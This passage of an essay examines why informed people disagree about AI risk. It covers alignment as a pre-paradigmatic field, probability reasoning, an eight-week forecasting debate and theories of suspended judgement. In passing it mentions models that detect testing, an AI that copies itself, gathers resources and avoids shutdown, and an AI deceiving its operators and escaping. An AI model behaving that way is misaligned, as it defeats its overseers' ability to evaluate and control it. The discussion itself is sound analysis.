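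But the score covers only ten known failures. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not generalise to research that is hard to check, and that the agents have nothing to optimise for when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. Somebody also has to combine the separate results into a judgement about whether the next system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this judgement can be badly wrong even if every result is correct, because the results may depend on the same assumptions. For example, if a model can tell when it is being tested, passing ten honesty tests might be little more evidence of honesty than passing one.

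So work on reducing known, measurable failures comes close to meeting Kuhn's criteria, but work on judging whether a much more capable system is safe does not. Alignment researchers who care mainly about that judgement could accept all of Chen and colleagues' numbers and still think the study doesn't address the main problem.

### Objections to the label

Kuhn's pattern may not apply to AI. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a pattern seen in the natural sciences but not in the social sciences or the humanities. Kuhn called his own distinction between the periods before and after a paradigm "much too schematic".

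There are exceptions even among the natural sciences. In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), a collection of responses to Kuhn, the philosopher Karl Popper objected that at least three kinds of theory about matter had competed since antiquity. Kuhn replied that until about 1920 the theory of matter didn't belong to any one scientific community. Many groups used such theories as tools, and how much a group needs to agree depends on what it does.

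Some sciences also skip the period of competing schools. Kuhn cites biochemistry, which grew out of already mature specialties. Part of alignment could grow out of machine learning in the same way. Chen and colleagues use machine learning's benchmarks and training methods, which suggests that this has begun.

A different objection is that alignment aims at a useful result. Kuhn set medicine, technology and law apart from the sciences because they exist mainly to meet an outside need. A scientist can put off a problem until the tools to solve it exist, but a doctor often can't. Shimi likewise argues that alignment researchers shouldn't all adopt a single paradigm. He divides their work into three parts:

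- working out what kinds of AI system people will build
- working out what it would mean for those systems to behave well
- finding a way to make them behave well, given some answer to the other two questions

If everyone studied an abstraction such as agency, they might eventually understand it well enough to solve the problem, but that kind of progress has taken decades or centuries in other fields. Progress might be rapid if everyone fixed their assumptions about future AI systems and good behaviour now, but they might be working on the wrong problem. Shimi therefore wants several paradigms to coexist, with researchers stating their assumptions.

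One critic replied that this would itself make alignment more paradigmatic by giving everyone a common map of the field, and Shimi largely agreed. In medicine, surgeons and vaccine researchers use very different methods, but they can usually agree on whether a patient has recovered. Alignment researchers can probably manage without a common method too, but they would struggle much more without a common way to tell whether a method has worked.

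The label can also mislead people into thinking that agreement is coming. Historians can call the electrical research of the 1730s pre-paradigmatic because they know Franklin's work later gave the field a paradigm. Astrologers had rival schools and failed predictions for many centuries, but astrology never became a science. Kuhn himself found it surprising that early disagreements in science ever largely disappear. "Non-paradigmatic" would describe a field's current state without implying that a paradigm will follow.

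### Does immaturity rule out confidence?

The LessWrong user shminux (2023), in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, asked how anyone could be nearly certain that AI will or won't cause human extinction, when people who work on alignment generally accept that their field is pre-paradigmatic. The argument behind the question is roughly this:

1. Alignment is pre-paradigmatic, so it has no theory that most researchers accept.
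2. In a field without such a theory, nobody should have a credence near 0 or 1.

Therefore nobody should have a credence near 0 or 1 that AI will cause human extinction.

The rule about credences can't be right in general. Electricians in 1740 had no accepted theory, but they had good reason to be sure that a rubbed glass rod would attract chaff. The rule can even be impossible to follow. Suppose someone has no idea when strong AGI will first arrive and assigns a probability to each of the next 20 years. It can first arrive in only one of them, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and at least one must be 5% or less. This person must therefore be at least 95% confident that strong AGI won't first arrive in that year, despite having no idea when it will.

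In the discussion that followed, shminux suggested that any probability of extinction between 10% and 90% could be reasonable. But staying within that range isn't neutral. If people assigned a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated disasters because they understood none of them, they would have to put the chance of at least one disaster at about 65%.

One person who replied pointed out how much evidence such numbers represent. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so going from 10% to 90% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 81. Going from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds by 101. Someone who starts with a 0.01% probability of extinction therefore needs slightly stronger evidence to reach 1% than to go from 10% to 90%.

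Another reply was that some conclusions hold under every rival theory. Similarly, an airliner pilot who has lost every control except the engine throttle, and has no good theory of how to steer with it, can't predict how long the flight will last or where it will end. But the pilot can be certain that the plane will come down, and can see that few of the ways it might come down are good.

Without a paradigm, it can still be reasonable to be confident in a conclusion if the rival theories all make it likely. Suppose there are three such theories, and the conclusion has a probability of 95%, 97% or 99% depending on which is true. A careful person might give each theory a credence of 30% and keep 10% for theories that nobody has thought of. The three theories contribute 0.3 × (0.95 + 0.97 + 0.99), or about 87%. The remaining 10% can add between 0 and 10 percentage points, so the person's overall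 credence in the conclusion must be between about 87% and 97%.

An immature field is a good reason to keep a larger reserve, but a field with a paradigm still needs one. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Physics was a mature science by then, but most physicists accepted the aether until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them to give it up.

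Some conclusions about AI hold under rival theories. For example, the two camps at the 2025 workshop both expected high benchmark scores within a few years, though they had very different views of what would happen next. The conclusion that AI leads to extinction depends on which theory one accepts. The airliner example assumes that the pilot has already lost control and that most landings are bad, and people who think AI is a normal technology dispute the corresponding claims about AI.

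Another commenter suggested, while admitting it was an oversimplification, that ignorance alone can justify expecting doom. Most possible arrangements of the atoms in the solar system would be useless to people, so someone who is maximally uncertain about the future should expect a useless one. But the same reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that your kitchen will probably be a random cloud of atoms tomorrow.

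When rival theories disagree about a conclusion, extreme confidence in it requires near-certainty that one of them is false. Suppose that on one theory the chance of extinction is at most 10%. Someone who gives that theory a credence of w can put the overall chance of extinction at no more than 1 − 0.9w, so an overall chance of 99% requires w to be about 1% or less. Likewise, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can give a credence of at most about 1% to a theory on which extinction is 90% likely. That is a very low credence to give either theory when informed people hold theories of both kinds and the field has no agreed standard for showing which is wrong, though someone might have an argument strong enough to justify it.

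## Why informed people do not converge

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested whether people disagree about AI because they have never listened to each other properly. In April and May 2023, it paid 22 people to argue about AI for eight weeks, and the two sides hardly changed their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result, and an article about the project appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

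### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven of the participants were sceptics who, in an earlier tournament, had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events a year or two ahead. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved this second group.

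The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction, or a collapse to fewer than a million people or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year, lasting at least a million years. The participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their forecasts of a catastrophe were:

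| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

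Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, each group's list for the other side mostly matched what the other side had written. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had missed one of the concerned group's arguments, that survival was doubtful because it required many things to go right. The sceptics had reasoned that extinction was unlikely because many things would have to go wrong.

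These two ways of dividing up the future can produce very different probabilities. If a catastrophe requires five independent events that each have a 50% chance of happening, its probability is about 3%. If avoiding a catastrophe requires all of five independent safeguards to work, and each has a 90% chance of working, the probability of catastrophe is about 41%. Both calculations are correct, but we can't use arithmetic to determine which description fits AI.

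The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do the most to change their minds about 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The one most likely to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if that happened, and the concerned participants would worry less if it didn't. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

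Small numbers are to be expected here because a person's credence today has to equal the average of their possible later credences, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who gives 0.1% today can't also see a better than 10% chance of giving 1% or more in 2030, because that alone would put the average above 0.1%. A confident sceptic therefore can't expect the answer to any question to change their mind much, though a surprising answer still could. Nobody asked the participants how they would react to several surprises at once.

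The two groups largely agreed that AGI is feasible. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group 40% to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

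The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how often informed people in general fail to converge. The sceptics had also already seen many of the same arguments in the earlier tournament and stayed below 1%, so the most persuadable sceptics may never have been in the group. Being able to summarise an argument isn't quite the same as appreciating how strong it is. But the participants had far more time and help than people usually get in an argument about AI, and this made very little difference to their disagreement.

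### The reasons people give in public

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied many more people in much less depth. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises behind each, from interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and 2026. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. They then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for claims that couldn't both be true. A disagreement counted as a root if it didn't depend on any of the pair's other disagreements.

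On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones:

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgements | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions accounted for the remaining 4% or so. Current facts made up the largest share of what the guests said, but a much smaller share of what they disagreed about. This fits the 2025 workshop, where the two camps agreed about the near future but disagreed about what would come after.

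The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, told Fridman that superintelligence would emerge gradually, so engineers could add safeguards as they went along. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the two researchers who surveyed impossibility results in AI, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven points of conflict between them, three of which were roots:

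- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones
- whether people's long history of finding countermeasures to new technologies tells us anything about a disaster that allows no second chance

The other four conflicts all depended on how gradually AI will improve.

The models classified the question about countermeasures as one of current fact, which shows a weakness in the categories. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree about everything that happened in the past and disagree only about whether it is a good guide to AI. In another comparison, the investor Marc Andreessen said that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions, while Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI might deceive its operators and escape. Koçak and colleagues comment that the two partly disagree about what counts as evidence, but the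 models classified this as a factual disagreement too, because the scheme has no separate category for it. The share of disagreements that are really about current facts may therefore be even lower than 19%.

These are the reasons people gave on one podcast, whose host chose the guests, and they may not be the reasons that convinced the speakers. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker left unsaid. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they didn't check the later steps, in which the models identified who disagreed about what. The 12,761 root disagreements that the models found about existential risk are weaker evidence than the same number of independent disagreements would be, because they all come from 193 conclusions that the researchers paired with one another in thousands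 of combinations.

Koçak and colleagues note that participants in the eight-week debate also disagreed more about causes and forecasts than about morals. Values and definitions seemed to matter more when guests discussed AI companions, because people disagreed about what a genuine relationship is. But this part of the data was small, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Asking experts for a date

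In June 2026 the institute published new results from its panel of experts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

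People can easily drop the condition when they repeat such dates. Someone who holds both of the median expert's views gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), so their median date without the condition is later than 2050. Comparing 2050 with Kokotajlo's 2030 would therefore understate the disagreement, and the two dates also use different definitions.

Critics caught a related mistake in an earlier result, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the panel. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole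 panel will. The institute has since corrected the wording.

Survey results also depend on who replies. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts to argue that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the people who answered came from conferences the pollsters had organised, and that the more recent survey had a response rate of only 31%. People who think AGI is a silly idea are probably less likely to answer a survey about when it will arrive.

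### How the same evidence can leave people apart

Two people can agree on all the evidence, reason perfectly and still disagree, if they started far apart. Bayes' rule shows how a credence should change:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Nora is 90% confident that AI will transform society within 20 years, so her odds are 9 to 1. Tom is 10% confident, so his are 1 to 9. They then learn something that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Nora's odds rise to 27 to 1, or about 96%, and Tom's rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. The same evidence has made both more confident, but they are still 71 percentage points apart.

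Tom would need evidence that multiplied his odds by 81 to reach the 90% where Nora started. Four independent pieces of evidence as strong as the first would be enough, because 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. By then Nora would be at 99.9%, less than ten points above him. So shared evidence brings people's estimates closer together if there is enough of it and they agree on what it means.

Informed people often disagree about what a piece of evidence means. Imagine that AI systems become much better at programming, but companies release hardly any more software than before. Nora, who gives the claim a 90% chance of being true, sees rapid progress that hasn't had time to spread. Tom, who gives it 10%, sees confirmation that the slowness of organisations matters more than the ability of AI systems. Suppose she thinks this news is three times as likely if the claim is true, and he thinks it is three times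 as likely if the claim is false. She then goes up to about 96% and he goes down to about 4%, so the same news widens the gap between them from 80 points to about 93.

Nora and Tom can disagree without either being irrational. How strongly evidence supports a claim depends on auxiliary assumptions, and they have different assumptions about how quickly companies adopt new tools. They could try to settle that question first, but they may well disagree about the evidence for it too.

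In one sense, the groups in the eight-week debate were further apart than Nora and Tom. At the end, the median sceptic's odds of a catastrophe were about 1 to 832, and the median concerned participant's were 1 to 4. These odds differ by a factor of 208, so moving from one to the other would take nearly five independent pieces of evidence as strong as the one in the example. The groups were also waiting for different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that research into one group's uncertainties would often not change the other group's views.

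### Two readings of history

Bayes' rule doesn't determine which beliefs people should start with. Fisher and Severini think that people's views about the future of AI come largely from their views about the history of technology. They divide "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, into those who think this is inevitable and those who think it merely likely. Some sceptics make long-range forecasts of their own, and others think such forecasts aren't worth making. Everyone in the debate has to decide whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and whether technological growth will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. Fisher and Severini say that science can't prove an answer to any of these questions.

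The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, who studies technological forecasting, have had a long argument about whether technology can keep growing exponentially. Modis thinks that anything that grows under competition follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. Kurzweil accepts this for individual technologies, but he thinks each one gives way to another with a steeper curve, so that technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

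Early data on a curve can't do much to settle this. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they have reached 32 and 31, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After ten years they are at 1,024 and 506. Even someone who is right about the shape can be wrong about the ceiling. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%.

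Views of history affected the eight-week debate. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both patterns are real, and the evidence the groups discussed didn't show which pattern AI would follow.

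But Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that questions like these "may never be fully answerable". They wrote in January 2025, when there was much less evidence about how AI affects AI research. Whether growth accelerates depends on quantities that economists have begun to estimate, if only roughly. People can also test whether a historical precedent fits AI. If AI is like electricity, companies should take decades to reorganise around it, so the comparison will be wrong if they do it in five years.

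Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference has little to do with temperament, because someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while someone who expects a break with it has to explain why, usually with a theory. Another reader agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about how the future will go are usually wrong. He said academic philosophy had taught him not to put much faith in argument, since so many of its convincing arguments fail to convince other philosophers.

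### Philosophy as a comparison

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers argues that philosophers do make progress, but that they have converged on the truth about the big questions much less than scientists have. Part of his evidence was a 2009 survey in which philosophers at 99 leading departments answered 30 questions. The only answer with more than 80% support was that there is an external world and that we can know about it.

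One of his explanations is that people who dislike a philosophical argument's conclusion can nearly always reject one of its premises without giving up much else. This is much harder in mathematics, where rejecting an axiom may mean losing many useful theorems, or in science, where rejecting a premise may mean denying instrument readings.

It is especially easy to reject the conclusion of a long argument, because small doubts about the premises add up. Someone who sees only a 5% chance that three independent premises are all true could give each one about 37%, and so think each is probably false. With ten premises, they could give each one 74%. A sceptic can therefore find every step of a long argument fairly plausible and still reject the conclusion without making a mistake, even if they can't say which step is wrong.

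Chalmers also says that arguments can leave people with a more sophisticated disagreement. People learn what they would have to deny to keep their view, and sometimes find that part of the dispute was about the meaning of words. Theoretical arguments about AGI have often had this effect. But unlike most of philosophy, the subject includes many questions about what will happen by a certain date.

### When an equal disagrees

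Someone who has thought hard about AI will know of equally intelligent, honest and well-informed people who have come to the opposite conclusion. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers and disagree about how to respond to them.

On a conciliatory view, you should move your belief a good way towards your peer's when you disagree. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither has much reason to stay confident. On a steadfast view, you may keep your belief if you judged the evidence correctly, even though a peer who reasoned badly disagrees. Thomas Kelly has defended a view of this kind.

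The steadfast view isn't much help to someone trying to tell whether they are the one who reasoned well, since each side will think it did. And someone who accepts the conciliatory view should apparently become less confident in it, because philosophers who are peers disagree about conciliation.

The conciliatory view also doesn't determine what probability people who disagree should adopt. If the median sceptic, at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant, at 20%, averaged their probabilities, both would end up at about 10%. That would multiply the sceptic's probability by more than 80 but only halve the concerned participant's. If they instead met halfway in terms of odds, the sceptic would multiply their odds by about 14, the concerned participant would divide theirs by the same amount, and both would end up at about 1.7%.

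Deciding who counts as a peer is even harder. In Christensen's example, friends who calculate different shares of a restaurant bill can check how often each of them has been right before. Adam Elga points out that people who disagree about a large moral or political question usually disagree about many connected questions too, so each has grounds for thinking the other unreliable on the whole subject. Similarly, someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments about AI won't regard a person who relies on them as equally likely to be right.

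Deferring to experts doesn't necessarily settle the disagreement either, because people disagree about who the experts are. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* quotes Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who decided that no academic field was the obvious place to look for expertise on the risks of advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom or some of the staff at MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute. The paper adds that others at the foundation thought neither expert surveys nor extrapolation could reliably anticipate breakthroughs. Fisher and Severini, by contrast, want political theorists, epistemologists and philosophers of history, science and technology to have a larger part in the debate.

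### Friends and incentives

For both groups in the eight-week debate, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Conformity could explain this, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat their peers as a source of information, because people whose reasoning you trust have probably learned something surprising if they change their minds.

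It is reasonable to give weight to the opinions of people you respect, but it is easy to count the same information several times. Suppose ten people whom Tom respects tell him that AI will transform society, and each is twice as likely to think so if it is true as if it is false. If all ten worked it out independently, their opinions together multiply the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and Tom should go from 10% to about 99%. If nine of them got the idea from the tenth, their opinions together only double the odds, and he should go to about 18%. In a close community, where people read the same books and talk to each other every week, it is very hard to know which case is nearer the truth. Two such communities could reach very different views even if everyone in them was honest.

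Critics often explain their opponents' views by what those opponents stand to gain. Andreessen has divided people who fear AI into naive ideologues and opportunists, such as chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out their competitors. An editorial in Nature argued nearly the opposite, that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* replies that some of the field's leading scientists share the concern, and that Nature can't have had the expertise to dismiss them so confidently. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected a different motive. If people who work on AI safety are right, he wrote, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

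There is a little evidence about why informed people disagree. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic. This could be because money influences people's opinions, or because people who are afraid of AI avoid jobs building it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 because of his fears about AI. He attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and says he is mildly depressed himself.

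A person's motives can't refute their argument, but they do affect how much we should learn from their opinion. If the head of an AI company would predict a transformation 90% of the time when one was coming and 80% of the time when one wasn't, the prediction multiplies the odds of a transformation by only 1.125. It should move Tom from 10% to about 11%. He would learn much more from a company head who said that the next model would be a disappointment.

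He could also look at how people's earlier forecasts turned out. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both forecasts were too late, but the experts' was closer, and the experts had also given a much higher probability of extinction from AI. Most of the questions from the 2023 debate will have answers by 2030, and one side may then have the better record. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should affect anyone's view of 2100, because people who are right about what AI can do by 2030 may still be wrong about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

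## What "we do not know" can mean

People who have listened to both sides of these disagreements often conclude that we don't know when AGI will arrive, or whether it will. But people use "we don't know" for at least four positions, and some are less modest than they sound.

### Four people who don't know

Suppose Anna, Ben, Carla and Dev are asked whether anyone will have built strong AGI, as the two camps defined it in 2025, by the end of 2040. All four answer "We don't know." Somebody then offers to trade them tickets that pay $100 if the answer turns out to be yes.

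Anna is suspending judgement. She has considered the question and believes neither answer. This alone doesn't determine what she should pay for a ticket.

Ben has a middling credence of 50%. If he cares only about his average winnings, he should buy tickets for less than $50 and sell them for more. His credence also limits what else he can believe. For example, he can't give more than 50% to strong AGI by 2035, because anything built by 2035 will also have been built by 2040.

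Carla thinks the evidence is too weak to support a single number, so she gives a range of 20% to 70%. She should buy below $20 and sell above $70, and she may decline to trade at prices in between. She commits to less than Ben does, but she still disagrees with anyone who puts the chance at 5% or 90%.

Dev refuses to give any probability and thinks nobody else should give one. If he is right, Kokotajlo was wrong to give a median date and sceptics are wrong to call strong AGI very unlikely. So although Dev may seem the humblest of the four, he is criticising what others have concluded from the evidence, and he needs reasons for that.

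### Suspending judgement

The philosopher Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that suspending judgement, as Anna does, takes more than lacking a belief either way. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgement about it, because they couldn't understand the question. Starting to think about a question isn't enough either, since someone might be interrupted and forget about it. And a person who refuses to form any belief about spiders' eyesight because he is too afraid to think about spiders isn't agnostic about it.

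Friedman concludes that suspending judgement is an attitude in its own right, a kind of settled indecision about what is true. People have reasons for it, as they do for beliefs, and they can keep it after losing those reasons. In her example, a man is agnostic about Martians because there is no way to find out whether they exist. Then NASA announces a new test for Martians but has no results yet. The man no longer has his reason for being agnostic, but he is still agnostic.

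The same thing can happen with AGI. In 2010 someone could have suspended judgement about an intelligence explosion because nobody had measured how AI affects AI research. People have now begun to measure it, so that reason no longer holds. Suspending judgement may still be right because the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, but this is a new reason, and people should check whether it is good enough.

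Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, adds that anyone who suspends judgement about a question has at least a mild interest in the answer. They needn't be working on the question, but it is on their list of things to find out. Matt McGrath objects that people can suspend judgement without any such interest. He imagines someone who has to judge whether a colleague should lose their job, and who expects better evidence next week. To avoid judging too early, this person somehow stops being curious about it until then. McGrath thinks this person is still suspending judgement. Friedman replies that if the person has really lost all interest, they have gone back to having no attitude to the question.

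In *Suspending is Believing*, Raleigh defends the rival view that suspending judgement always involves a belief about one's own position, roughly that one can't yet tell from one's evidence what the answer is. This explains how evidence can make it unreasonable to suspend judgement, since evidence can show that this belief is false.

Either view can be used to answer people who say "nobody knows" to end a discussion of AGI. On Friedman's view, people who don't care what the answer is aren't suspending judgement. Raleigh's view implies that people who do suspend judgement believe something about their evidence, and others can ask them to defend that belief.

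### Why suspending judgement isn't the same as 50%

A person can suspend judgement about a claim while having a credence in it far from 50%. In Raleigh's example, you may think it very unlikely that your lottery ticket has won and still suspend judgement about whether it has.

In *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, Brössel and Eder discuss a problem that Friedman raised. An urn contains only red and blue marbles, and you don't know how many there are of each or how the marbles are drawn. It seems reasonable to suspend judgement about whether any particular marble drawn will be blue, and also about whether all of the first ten will be. But if you give each marble a 50% chance of being blue and treat the draws as independent, you must give a chance of only 1 in 1,024 to all ten being blue, and 1,023 in 1,024 to at least one being blue.

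It can be a mistake to translate "I have no idea" into "50%". If strong AGI required ten independent discoveries and Ben gave each a 50% chance of happening by 2040, he would have to be almost certain that strong AGI won't arrive by then. If any one of the ten were enough, he would have to be almost certain that it will.

Someone can suspend judgement about several claims without finding them equally likely. Brössel and Eder point out that people would rather bet that some of the marbles are blue than that all of them are. Similarly, Anna can suspend judgement about both AGI by 2040 and AGI by 2060 while recognising that AGI by 2060 is at least as likely.

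Brössel and Eder compare a person deciding what to think with a layperson weighing the advice of several experts. On their account, a credence is a weighted average of what different ways of reasoning recommend. Suppose Ben thinks that trends in benchmark scores imply a 90% chance of strong AGI by 2040, and that the slow spread of earlier technologies implies 10%. If he gives the two methods equal weight, his credence is 50%. Someone else might get 50% from both methods and so have the same credence, but Ben's would change much more if he learned that one method was unreliable. Brössel and Eder therefore think that whether someone is suspending judgement depends partly on their attitude to their own credence.

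### Ellsberg's urn

Carla shows how little she knows in a different way. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, each with 100 balls. One has 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other also has only red and black balls, but you don't know how many of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Many people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they are betting on.

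No single credence can justify preferring the known urn for both bets. If you prefer it when betting on red, your credence in drawing red from the unknown urn must be below 50%. If you also prefer it when betting on black, your credence in drawing black from the unknown urn must be below 50% too. But every ball in that urn is either red or black, so the two credences have to add up to 100%.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve ran experiments to find what known chance of drawing a red ball makes a bet as attractive to people as a bet on the unknown urn. Someone who finds a bet on an urn with 40 red balls equally attractive, for example, is willing to give up ten percentage points to avoid an unknown mixture.

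People with a range of credences can prefer the known urn without contradicting themselves. Suppose Carla thinks the unknown urn could have anything from 10 to 90 red balls. Her credences for drawing red and for drawing black then both range from 10% to 90%. A $100 bet on either colour from the unknown urn is worth between $10 and $90 to her, while the same bet on the known urn is worth $50. If she judges bets by the least they could be worth, she will prefer the known urn for both colours.

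The main objection to ranges is that evidence can make them wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose Carla's friend tosses a fair coin, draws a ball from the unknown urn and keeps both hidden. Carla's credence in heads is exactly 50%. The friend then truthfully tells her that the results match, so they are either heads and red or tails and black.

If the urn has 90 red balls, the chance of heads and red was 45% and the chance of tails and black was 5%, so Carla should now be 90% confident of heads. If the urn has 10 red balls, she should be 10% confident. Since she doesn't know which it is, her credence in heads has gone from 50% to a range of 10% to 90%. She would have ended up with the same range if the friend had told her that the results didn't match, so she knows in advance that her credence will become less precise whatever the friend says. If she judges bets by their worst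 case, she would pay $40 for a bet that pays $100 on heads before she hears from the friend but not afterwards, and she might even pay the friend not to tell her.

Defenders of ranges reply that Carla should be less sure, because the coin's result now depends on an urn she knows very little about. She has also learned how the coin is connected to the urn. If she later finds out that the urn has 90 red balls, she can be 90% confident of heads, whereas before her friend spoke she could not have used that fact to predict the coin. This defends Carla's beliefs well, but it is still strange that she would pay to avoid free information. A defender can give up the rule of judging bets by their worst case, but that removes one reason for having a range. *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* questions whether it is ever desirable to avoid bets because their probabilities are unknown.

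Something like dilation can happen in arguments about AGI. Someone who thought the probability of an intelligence explosion was about 50% might learn that it depends on the ratio λ/β, which economists have measured only roughly. They could reasonably become less sure of their 50%, even though they now know more, including what to measure.

### Ngo and Soares on Knightian uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risks, such as the roll of a die, whose probabilities people can calculate, and uncertainties, whose probabilities they can't. People who refuse to put a number on AGI often say that it involves Knightian uncertainty. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, uses the term for flaws and gaps in your picture of the world that you can't account for directly. He describes three ways in which you might be asking the wrong question:

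- The question may be ambiguous. Someone in 1923 who asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years probably wasn't thinking of people who had become digital.
- It may rest on a mistake, like asking how heavy phlogiston is. Phlogiston was a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and it doesn't exist.
- The answer may be something you can't yet imagine. Someone in 1823 who asked whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 would hardly have thought of computer science.

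Ngo thinks people talk past each other because some allow for this kind of ignorance when they report a credence and others don't. In his example, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%. Another replies that nobody can forecast so well, and they never discuss why the first person is worried. Ngo says this kept happening in his 2021 dialogues with Yudkowsky. He recommends describing your reasoning instead of giving a number, for example by saying you see very few plausible ways for people to survive. A listener who distrusts forecasts can still ask about those ways.

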